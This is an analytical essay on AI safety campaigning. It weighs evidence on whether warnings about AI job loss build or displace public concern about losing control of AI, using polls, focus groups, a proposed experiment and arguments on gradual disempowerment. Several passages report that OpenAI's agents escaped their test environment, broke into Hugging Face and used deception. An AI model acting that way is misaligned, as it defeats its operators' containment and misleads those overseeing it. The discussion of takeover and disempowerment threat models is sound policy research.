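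There is also little direct evidence that people avoid such messages. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, showed people material on catastrophic risk for about three minutes. Afterward, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This was a pilot by an advocate, and people often report the change they think a researcher wants. Even so, if people had a strong tendency to shut out such messages, these figures should have been lower.

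A simpler explanation may be that people find a message about layoffs more compelling because they believe it. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research group Rethink Priorities asked people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction to explain why. Many thought other problems were more urgent, and others did not believe that AI could cause extinction or thought that it was not a threat yet. A defender of terror management theory could reply that people invent such reasons to protect themselves, but the reasons may be sincere.

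An experiment could test whether warnings about losing control of AI do badly because people avoid thinking about death or because they don't believe the warnings. Researchers could write two warnings, one that mentions mass death and one that describes people permanently unable to shut the systems down. If avoidance is the problem, the second should do much better. If disbelief is the problem, both should do badly, and both should improve when readers first see evidence that AI systems have already escaped their operators' control.

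Such evidence has grown since Seismic ran its test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine months later, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message to both sides that mentions the incident after jobs and before catastrophe. Extinction might still rank last if Seismic repeated its test today, but the 2025 ranking is no longer a reliable guide to how far behind it would be.

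## Whether worry about jobs leads to worry about loss of control

Seismic's respondents ranked messages about jobs above messages about extinction, but the ranking can't show whether people moved by a warning about layoffs go on to worry about losing control of AI. Organizers who expect the first worry to lead to the second disagree with skeptics who expect it to crowd the second out, and hardly anyone has measured which happens. The closest evidence comes from focus groups in the summer of 2026 and a large 2024 experiment that tested the opposite direction.

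### How fear for jobs could spread

The simplest route from worry about jobs to worry about loss of control is general distrust of AI companies. A call-center worker who learns that her employer trained a chatbot on her recorded calls, then cut her hours, may decide that the people behind such tools don't care whom they hurt. If she later hears that the same industry is building systems it can't reliably shut down, she already believes the industry is careless. Any grievance against the companies should have this effect, so a privacy scandal might work as well as layoffs. Distrust makes it easier to believe that a company is reckless, but not that a machine could escape human control.

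A campaigner can also earn trust by warning about a familiar harm and use it when warning about an unfamiliar one. Suppose a union organizer warns a newsroom that management will replace its copy editors, and six months later management does. When she next says that AI agents are slipping out of their developers' control, the editors have a reason to listen. But they trust her personally, and only because her earlier warning came true.

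Other campaigners tell the story in an order that makes each step seem small. They begin with what AI already does, such as a clerk's work, then move to what it has started to do, such as breaking into computers, and finish with what it might do next. The weak point is the jump from the clerk's work to the break-ins, because skill at reading medical bills is no reason to think software would resist its operators.

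### How jobs could push catastrophe aside

Worry about layoffs could crowd out worry about loss of control without making anyone less afraid of it. A voter might rate her worry about layoffs at 3 out of 10 and her worry about losing control of AI at 4, then rate them 9 and 4 after a year of news about layoffs. If a pollster then asked for her biggest worry about AI, she would say layoffs, and her representative would hear only that. A survey that asked only how much she fears loss of control would miss the change.

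Governments could also satisfy people angry about layoffs with cheaper remedies, such as severance pay, retraining or advance notice, before those people start to demand safety rules. California's new requirement that companies tell workers when AI causes a layoff, for example, does not limit how anyone trains or tests a model. If such measures satisfy most of the people a jobs campaign recruited, those people will stop campaigning.

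If most people who join the safety movement over jobs later leave, whether the jobs campaign helped the movement depends on what the organizers would otherwise have done. Suppose 1,000 people join because of layoffs, 100 of them come to care about loss of control, and the other 900 leave when the state funds retraining. The movement has gained 100 people. If the same organizers could have recruited 200 by talking about loss of control from the start, the jobs campaign left the movement with 100 fewer supporters than it could have had. If they could have recruited only 20, the campaign left it with 80 more. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

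### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious, a message-testing firm, tried the step-by-step story on small audiences using dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script so that researchers can see which sentences gain or lose their support. It tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately, on July 28 and 29 and again on August 13 and 20, 2026.

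The researchers began with a theory much like the organizers'. They expected to need current worries first, to use the credibility this gained them to introduce catastrophe, and then to turn to regulation. The script therefore opened with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy. Later it reached people using AI to cause mass harm or to control others, and AI that threatens humanity on its own. It closed with six proposals:

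- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for dangers.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would get more say over data centers.

In July, the script tried to make catastrophe plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the grounds that people who run AI companies should know. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The conservatives had already heard about jobs, children and privacy by then, so their agreement about present harms had not led them to accept that catastrophe was plausible.

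The distrust that makes a jobs message work may also have led some people in the groups to dismiss AI executives' warnings about extinction, since a listener who thinks the executives would say anything for money has no reason to believe them. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because more Democrats than Republicans suspect the companies of wanting to replace workers, and the liberals in the groups were still willing to consider what the executives said.

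Between the two rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in became public. OpenAI's agents had got out of the closed environment meant to contain them and had used deception along the way. Engagious replaced the executives in its script with this story, which the firm says had "a sizable persuasive effect." Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that the July groups had treated as conjecture now seemed real to people of both ideologies.

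This is good news for campaigners who want to talk about loss of control, but weak evidence that worry about jobs leads people to worry about it. Both scripts opened with present harms, and only the one that included the incident succeeded among conservatives. No group heard about the incident without the opening about jobs, so the opening may have prepared people for it or had no effect.

Other things besides the incident changed between the rounds. The August script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, after which participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. An argument that AI is "dehumanizing" replaced a weaker one that it makes people dumber. Engagious published no participant numbers or dial scores in its summary, and with groups this small, the August participants may have been easier to persuade. They also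 heard the story weeks before Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so a conservative who hears about Hugging Face now has a reason to dismiss it that the August groups lacked.

### Support for rules without fear of catastrophe

Participants in the July groups supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A conservative who thought talk of extinction was nonsense could still want companies to report dangerous incidents and have a way to turn their systems off.

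If that is true of voters in general, campaigners don't need carryover to win support for safety rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a national poll that supports this. On June 10 and 11, 1,007 likely voters repeatedly chose between policies for advanced AI, and a majority or plurality chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever they were offered. The institute favors regulation and chose which alternatives to offer. But it finished the interviews before the Hugging Face break-in, so support for rules did not depend on that shock.

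This kind of support is easy to express. People who hear about a kill switch aren't told about its possible drawbacks, and two of the six proposals, on state laws and data centers, appeal to people with no interest in dangerous models. Conservatives in the August groups accepted regulation "grudgingly." They mistrusted bureaucracy, so they preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation." Some of the men worried that nothing would bind China, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently.

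Support that isn't based on fear may also be easier to lose. People who back a testing requirement because it sounds sensible may be less likely to notice a lobbyist trying to weaken it, or to call their senator about it, than people who fear losing control of AI. Engagious measured approval during a session, and nobody has followed its participants to see what they did later.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

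The best experiment on attention and AI risk tested the older complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) surveyed 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

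The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs, about AI's catastrophic threats, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

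The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would look true by chance, so the last column gives the result after correcting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Date | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Still significant after correction? |
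|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harms | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
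| Likelihood of immediate harms | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale equals one reader in four moving up a point. The headlines therefore made catastrophe seem somewhat more possible without consistently lowering concern about present harms. On capability, that concern rose a little.

One result is consistent with distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The drop did not appear a month later in a larger sample. The June estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 (calculated from its p-value), so a true drop of 0.2 is still possible but one of 0.42 is unlikely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks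 "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

### Why that result can't be reversed

This does not show that talk of job loss leaves concern about catastrophe intact, because the two worries differ in ways that matter for the effect.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. A worry that people already hold firmly and can check against their own lives is hard to reduce with five headlines. Concern about losing control of AI is newer and weaker for most people, so it might be easier to raise or displace.

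A reader who believes AI could wipe out humanity has good reason to believe it could also take a paralegal's job. That may be why the extinction headlines slightly raised belief in AI's capability to cause present harms. But AI's ability to take a paralegal's job is very little evidence that it could kill anyone.

The remedies also differ. A worker who fears a layoff might be content with wage insurance. A government could not satisfy someone who fears extinction so cheaply, because no modest payment removes that danger.

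Hoes and Gilardi may already have data that partly answer this question. One of their groups read only about immediate harms, and everyone in the June study also rated existential risks. Their data are public, so a researcher could quickly compare that group's ratings of existential risk with the control group's. The comparison would test the effect of reading about present harms in general, not job loss specifically. Participants also saw the headlines in 2024, before many of them could have known someone whose work AI had taken over.

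Ratings also don't measure what happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the political version of the complaint by separating questions that people usually treat as one. It asks whether legislators are concentrating on future dangers, whether talk of extinction caused that, and whether present harms then got less attention. It finds the complaint largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms held steady or grew while people were also discussing extinction.

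Leicht's prediction should be tested the same way. If Congress passed three bills on layoffs and none on dangerous models in one session, legislators might have ignored dangerous models anyway. Showing that the jobs issue crowded out action on dangerous models would require evidence that legislators had been about to act.

### The nearest evidence on the reverse question

Battiston and colleagues' experiment on political speeches comes closest to testing whether worry about jobs leads to worry about loss of control, though they designed it for another purpose. Their pessimistic speech warned about jobs and complained that the benefits of AI would go to "tech tycoons." All participants, including the control group, then wrote two arguments for or against government action, and a language model sorted the arguments into themes. One theme was job losses. Another was a broad category of other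 objections to AI, which appears to include security (with threats to human existence), damage to human values, distrust of AI companies, and a general need for regulation.

Respondents have only two boxes to fill, so this question works like limited attention. Fewer people should mention other worries if a speech about jobs crowds them out, and more should if it spreads distrust.

The speech made Americans 11.5 points more likely to mention job losses. Their mentions of the other objections rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4. Germans showed the same pattern. In Italy, mentions of job losses rose by 17.3 points and mentions of the other objections fell by 5.2. This suggests some crowding out in Italy, where the speech also had its largest effect. None of the three countries showed any sign of carryover, even though the speech attacked the companies' owners,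 which should have encouraged it if distrust spreads easily.

The category is too broad to show much. A rise in fear of losing control could be offset by a fall in complaints about regulation, and few people in late 2024 were likely to mention extinction unprompted. Among participants who made few mistakes on questions about the text, the speech did raise other objections, by 3.4 points. But the optimistic speech raised them by 5.9 points, which makes no sense as an effect of persuasion. The control group had no text to answer questions about, so this analysis probably compares careful readers with the whole control group.

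The speech's effects also faded. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed on whether the government should intervene or on any policy. An American presidential election took place in between and may have outweighed a three-paragraph speech. Campaigners who want one worry to lead to another have to repeat their message or make their whole case in one sitting.

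Surveys find that people who worry more about AI taking jobs also tend to worry more about losing control of AI. Travis M.'s *Study Report* gives the results of Clearer Thinking's survey on 16 concerns about AI. Job loss came fourth, people ceding more and more control to AI came seventh, and superintelligence came thirteenth. All the concerns correlated positively with one another, at 0.48 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

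Carryover from one worry to another would produce this pattern, but so would a general tendency to worry or to choose high numbers on any scale. A correlation of 0.48 means that worry about one AI harm accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in worry about another (0.48 squared). That correlation is an average over 120 pairs of concerns, so the link between jobs and superintelligence could be weaker or stronger. Hoes and Gilardi, whose sample was far larger, found that concerns about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters. The findings are compatible if the clusters are correlated, so that most worried people worry about both and a minority about only one.

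To tell whether worry about jobs leads to worry about losing control of AI, or whether anxious people simply have both worries, a researcher could interview the same people every few months. She could then check whether those who grew more afraid for their jobs later became more afraid of losing control than others who had started out equally anxious. None of these surveys did this.

Clearer Thinking also randomly gave half of its participants a longer description of each danger, with examples. Their concern was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be chance. Similarly, UC Merced quotes Menon and Zhang's conclusion that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn." Travis M. suggests that concern might rise if hypothetical dangers happened and people heard about them. The Engagious groups reacted to Hugging Face in much that way ten months later.

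Stories from political canvassers are even weaker evidence. Some find voters surprisingly ready to agree that we could lose control of AI, often after a conversation that began with jobs. But a voter who agrees may mean that companies, her employer or the government will control AI and she won't, rather than that no one will be able to control it. Canvassers also remember the good conversations, and voters may agree out of politeness. Canvassers could learn more by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the voter thinks the companies themselves could fail to shut a system down.

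Some evidence also suggests that people can come to worry about catastrophe without first worrying about jobs. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. During the roughly hour-long event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Estimates rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, and none of them lowered their estimate.

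The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them already put the risk at around 50 percent or more. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A laid-off paralegal who has never thought about the subject might react quite differently. Still, an hour of direct argument seems able to shift the views of interested newcomers, so organizers who start with job loss instead should have to show that their approach works better.

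National opinion also shifted while campaigners were debating this question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a September Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Fear for jobs was also high by then, but the poll came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and days after Amodei's essay on slowing down, so it can't show which of these influenced opinion. Conservatives in the July focus groups did not believe the executives, so either many conservatives had changed their minds by September or the majority came mostly from everyone else.

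### Experiments that came close

No experiment published by early December 2026 seems to have given people a message about jobs and then measured their fear of losing control of AI. Two studies from 2026 came close. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked the same people about losing human control and about AI replacing workers, but it varied whether the texts described AI in humanlike terms, not whether they mentioned jobs. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) was due to run from June 16 to 27, with videos and information about capital as the treatments. Its registered outcomes include expectations about work, redistribution and AI regulation, but none of the main ones concerns loss of control, and adding a question about that would have let the study test whether one worry leads to the other.

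### The missing experiment

The experiment would be simple to run. Everyone reads two short passages of equal length, and a computer randomly assigns each person to one of four groups:

- The control group reads two passages that have nothing to do with AI.
- The jobs group reads a warning about AI and layoffs, along with one of the unrelated passages.
- The loss-of-control group reads an unrelated passage and then a warning about AI systems that people can't shut down.
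- The sequence group reads the warning about layoffs and then the warning about loss of control.

The unrelated passages are there because people who read two warnings would otherwise spend longer on the subject than people who read one, and the extra time could explain any difference.

Afterward, everyone would rate their concern about losing control of AI and say whether they support a specific safety rule, such as compulsory testing before release. They would also divide 100 points among several AI problems according to how much attention Congress should give each. This last question is important because it makes people choose between problems, as Congress must when its time is limited. The table shows how the jobs group would compare with the control group under each outcome.

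| Outcome | Concern about loss of control | Support for a testing rule | Points for loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover | Higher | Probably higher | Same or higher |
| Crowding out | Same or lower | Same or lower | Lower |
| No effect on beliefs about catastrophe | Same | Same | Same |
| Support for safety rules without changed beliefs | Same | Higher | Same |

Campaigners would care most about how the sequence group compares with the loss-of-control group. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 percent of the control group were very concerned about losing control, against 51 percent of the jobs group, 57 percent of the loss-of-control group and 62 percent of the sequence group. The warning about layoffs would have had almost no effect alone, but it would have made the loss-of-control warning more persuasive, as the organizers say it does. If the sequence group were also at 57 percent,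 opening with jobs would have added nothing, and at 53 percent it would have made the loss-of-control warning less persuasive.

The experiment needs a lot of people. The usual target is 80 percent power, which means that if the effect is real, the researchers have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. For a difference of 5 percentage points when about half of people agree, the number needed in each group is

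n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Four groups come to about 6,280 people.

Testing whether the message works differently on Republicans and Democrats takes far more people, because the researchers would subtract one party's estimated effect from the other's, and the result would carry the sampling error of both estimates. To detect a 5-point difference between the parties' effects, they would need about 3,140 people from each party in each group, or roughly 25,000 in all. Many studies that cover both parties report that a message works equally well on each, probably because most of them could not have detected a moderate difference.

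The effect may be smaller than 5 points. The speech that Battiston and colleagues tested called for government action and raised demand for it by 6.7 points. A message about jobs should have a smaller effect on worry about loss of control. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 9,800 people in each group, so if an experiment with 1,570 per group found nothing, any carryover from a single message would probably be small, but the experiment couldn't rule it out.

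The experiment would be affordable. At an assumed $3 per person, the smaller version would cost about $19,000 and the version that compares the parties about $75,000, which is about a tenth of 1 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on the 2026 House and Senate races. A campaign may have already run the experiment without publishing the results.

The study would be more useful if half of those who read about loss of control got the Hugging Face story and half got a warning without it, because the Engagious groups responded more to an incident than to an argument. Researchers should also contact everyone again after a month or two, because the effects Battiston and colleagues found had vanished by then. Many people will not answer the second time, so researchers would need to recruit extra people at the start.

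The experiment should also test whether protections for workers reduce support for testing dangerous models. Half of the jobs group could read one more true sentence, saying that California now requires companies to tell workers when AI causes a layoff. If support is lower in that half, winning such protections would lose the safety movement some of its new supporters, and campaigners would have to decide which law to ask for first.

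## Whether job loss and loss of control are one problem

An experiment on whether worry about job loss leads to worry about loss of control treats the two as separate dangers. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-run effects of AI, thinks they are usually the same danger. If she is right, a campaigner who talks about layoffs is already describing part of how people could lose control. Otherwise, talk of layoffs is only a way to start a conversation about loss of control, and the people it attracts may want remedies that do nothing about dangerous models.

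At a 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that Altman had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, recalls in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that people widely mocked the senator on Twitter. Two years after the hearing, Whittlestone wondered whether the two threats were so separate after all.

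### Grace's argument

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, reduces the case for human extinction to three premises:

1. People will make AI that can do everything better than humans.
2. They will turn that AI into agents that act in the world independently and do what they want.
3. They will not make those agents want the right things.

If all three are true, people get fewer resources and less influence because they share the world with more capable agents that have different goals. This can happen without the agents killing anyone. People usually get what they want by earning salaries, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and a more capable agent could outdo them at each. For example, a family could have less and less say over its own life as its shop loses customers to firms that AI runs, funds that AI manages earn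 far more than its savings do, and AI lobbyists write the town's tax rules.

Grace accepts that if people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be enormous but would probably not lead to extinction. She thinks the two dangers are connected because people could hardly be unemployable and still be good at political strategy and persuasion. An AI that argues cases better than any lawyer, for example, would presumably also lobby better than any lobbyist.

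Job loss requires only a weak version of the first premise, so layoffs are poor evidence for the other two. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence for both, though nobody lost a job because of it.

In a companion post two days earlier, Grace separated the cheap new supply of mental work from the arrival of new agents with their own values. She thought neither would probably cause extinction alone, and that the extra labor by itself would be very good for people. The danger, in her view, comes when most of the new labor belongs to the new agents. She also conceded that AI could end employment and leave people safe if it cared about them in the right way, and that a sufficiently capable system could exterminate people who still had jobs.

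One objection to the claim that unemployable people would become powerless is that most Americans over 65 don't work, yet politicians court them because they have votes, savings and legal rights. But retirees live among workers who are mostly their children and who expect to retire themselves. If everyone were retired and surrounded by more capable agents with no such ties to them, people's votes and savings might count for less.

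### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how that could happen even if no AI schemes against anyone. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also can't run without human labor, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. This dependence on labor is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

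Wages have made up about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because they earn money from work. If AI did the work, that money would by default go elsewhere, and companies would sell to whoever had it.

Governments depend on people too. They need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to build schools, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less answerable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less answerable to its citizens.

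Unions already know this argument on a smaller scale. A dockworkers' strike hurts a port because ships have to wait. If machines loaded every ship, even a year-long strike would cost the port nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the problem. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. Competition could drive both. A company that requires human approval of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't, so each manager has a good reason to hand a few more decisions to AI. Tests of individual models might find nothing wrong, since every AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

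*Gradual Disempowerment* is the best support for the idea that the job message describes part of the danger. A worker who complains that "they won't need us anymore" has stated the paper's central mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they leave their social side underdeveloped, and the objection has some force. States' need for their citizens may explain why they first granted rights but not why they keep them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes and employs its people, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost no one.

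### Which would come first

Loss of control could also come before permanent mass job loss, which is the wrong order for campaigners. In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Holden Karnofsky argues that automating trucks would not be enough to put America's more than 3 million truck drivers permanently out of work, since they would find other jobs, as workers have through centuries of automation. AI would have to beat them at essentially everything anyone would pay for, including caring for people and delicate manual work.

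Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers might come before AI that can replace drivers and nurses, because science requires less dexterity and personal contact. Such AI could speed up technology enormously and perhaps cause human extinction while people in those other jobs were still employed. Anyone who waited for mass unemployment before worrying would then worry too late or not at all.

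Events in 2026 loosely fit this order, since an AI system got out of its developer's control well before AI had eliminated most office jobs. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in a year when American unemployment fell to 4 percent. The breakout was one incident and far from a takeover.

Karnofsky sets aside temporary displacement as ordinary churn, but it is mostly what unions and populists mean by job loss. A copywriter who spends three years looking for work has lost a great deal even if she eventually finds some. Displacement from particular jobs needs only moderately capable AI, and the payroll data suggest that it may have begun. Grace's argument is about the permanent end of paid work, which would need AI that beats people at almost everything. A campaigner who cites this year's layoffs as the first stage of human disempowerment is linking two developments that could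 be decades apart or come in the opposite order.

### When AI stays under control

If engineers solved the control problem and every AI system did what its owner asked, employers could still automate most jobs. Grace's second and third premises would be false, and humanity would not die out, since even a single person who owned all the machines would want to feed family and friends. Everyone else would depend on the owners' goodwill or on a government strong enough to tax them. Many people would call that a catastrophe, but it would result from who owns AI rather than from losing control of it.

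If the government taxed the owners and shared the money fairly, mass unemployment might not be a disaster, since many retired people are happy without work. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost influence over where civilization goes. It defines permanent disempowerment as people losing the practical ability to challenge and change important decisions, with no realistic means of getting it back.

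That definition suggests judging any scheme for sharing the wealth by whether the recipients could change it. Voters keep their influence if they can make Congress raise or redesign the payment, but they lose it, however large the checks are, if the payment comes from institutions that no one can overrule.

### Employment at very low wages

Unemployment figures could also miss the problem. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

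In an hour, an AI system can write 20 contracts or 10 lesson plans, and a teacher can write 1 contract or 2 lesson plans. The AI is faster at both. But in the time it takes to write one lesson plan, the AI could write two contracts, while the teacher could write only half of one. More gets done if the AI writes contracts and the teacher writes lesson plans, so the teacher stays employed.

If a teacher can write two lesson plans an hour and an AI can write ten, her pay depends on how scarce AI time is. If an hour of AI time sells for $1, the AI can produce a lesson plan for 10 cents, and the teacher can earn at most 20 cents an hour. If an hour sells for $500, a lesson plan costs $50 and she can earn up to $100 an hour. Unemployment could be zero in both cases.

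People don't hire chimpanzees because training and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth, and people could one day be in the same position. Short of that, *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* concludes that long-term unemployment gets far too much attention, though it acknowledges that full employment at extremely low wages would also be bad.

Comparative advantage also assumes that both sides respect property. It explains why a stronger party would gain from trading with a weaker one, but not why the stronger party wouldn't simply take what it wanted. People who fear losing control of AI largely fear that AI would do that, and in that case "unemployment" would be a misleading name for the problem.

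### What each remedy would address

If job loss and loss of control were the same problem, one policy should help with both. The table compares how five remedies would affect job loss, the gradual loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, and AI that escapes its operators.

| Remedy | Job loss | Gradual loss of influence | AI that escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Partly, if AI can't yet do the new jobs | No | No |
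| Income support | Replaces pay, not work | No, and may increase dependence on the state | No |
| Limits on automation, such as a required human operator | Yes, while they last | Partly, because institutions go on needing people | Very little, because labs can still build the models |
| Testing models before release | No | No, if each model does as its owner asks | Partly, if the tests detect the danger |
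| A pause on building more capable models | Partly, because employers can still use existing ones | Delays it | Yes, while everyone observes it |

Only the pause does something about all three dangers, and it would help a laid-off worker very little, since the software that replaced her would keep running. Retraining and income support, the remedies governments turn to most readily, do nothing about the two dangers other than job loss.

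Income support might make the gradual loss of influence worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that hands out most of the wealth AI creates would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, while the citizens would depend on its payments. The state would then be responsible for keeping the economy working for people, and it faces pressures of its own. How much this matters depends on how well elections work when citizens lack economic leverage, so someone who trusts elections to be enough can support a basic income without this worry.

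Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in June 2026 which of seven policies they would request, allowing more than one answer. About 40 percent chose a tax on AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans, 37 percent chose free retraining, 36 percent chose easier access to unemployment benefits and 18 percent chose a ban on using AI. The leading answers were all ways of adjusting to AI, but the list did not include safety tests or a pause on research, so the poll can't show how much support those would have had.

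*How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, by Bharat Ramamurti, reports that when Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where machines do almost all paid work, they preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income. Trump voters leaned toward the job guarantee, while people who had voted for both Biden and Harris were more open to a basic income. Respondents valued jobs for dignity and purpose. A guaranteed job could provide both without giving workers power over the economy, because an employer that invents work for people doesn't need them and would lose nothing if they went on strike.

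Whittlestone notes that a concern with power leads to different policies than a concern with livelihoods. Protecting workers' livelihoods gives no reason to favor one occupation over another, except by the number of people in it. Someone worried about human control would instead keep people in the jobs that give them influence over important institutions, perhaps in government or infrastructure. By that reasoning, a police force matters more than a call center because officers can refuse an unlawful order. But call-center workers are the ones losing work, and a union representing them would gain nothing from a law reserving police jobs for people.

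The same mismatch appears in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, a position paper by Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty that tries to bring the two causes together. The paper argues that the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the damage to workers' agency and dignity, and it cites *Gradual Disempowerment* as a reason for safety researchers to care. Its recommendations include support for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI, and better detection of AI-generated content. These would help illustrators and writers get paid, but none would keep a government dependent on its citizens or find out whether a model resists shutdown.

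Two people can both believe that AI will leave humans without power, yet one may want a dividend while the other wants to stop the next model. Limits on automation are the most likely common ground between unions and people who fear gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around rules that cost them more, and countries that adopt limits may fall behind those that don't. These limits would do little to address the fears of people who mainly worry about AI suddenly escaping human control.

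### Whether labor unrest could win a research ban

Workers don't have to fear extinction to help prevent it. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred want a labor coalition to win a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, and their plan relies on workers' anger alone. They were responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred find that hard to defend ethically and doubt it would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a glitch more easily than they could explain away mass layoffs. A huge accident might come too late, and a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

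The plan succeeds only if four things happen:

1. AI displaces workers quickly in many countries, or convinces them that it is about to.
2. The unrest comes before any lab builds a model that threatens humanity.
3. Workers demand a ban on research, and don't settle for money or rules at work.
4. Governments adopt the ban together and go on enforcing it.

If each step had a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 13 percent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Given the stakes, trying might still be worthwhile if it had little downside. The 60 percent is invented, and some steps look less likely than that.

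The plan's first step depends on a sudden shock, but so far employers have mostly displaced people by leaving posts unfilled. Graduates who get no reply to their applications have no coworkers to walk out with. The two philosophers allow that the expectation of automation might be enough, but seven in ten Americans already expect fewer jobs, and nothing like mass unrest has followed.

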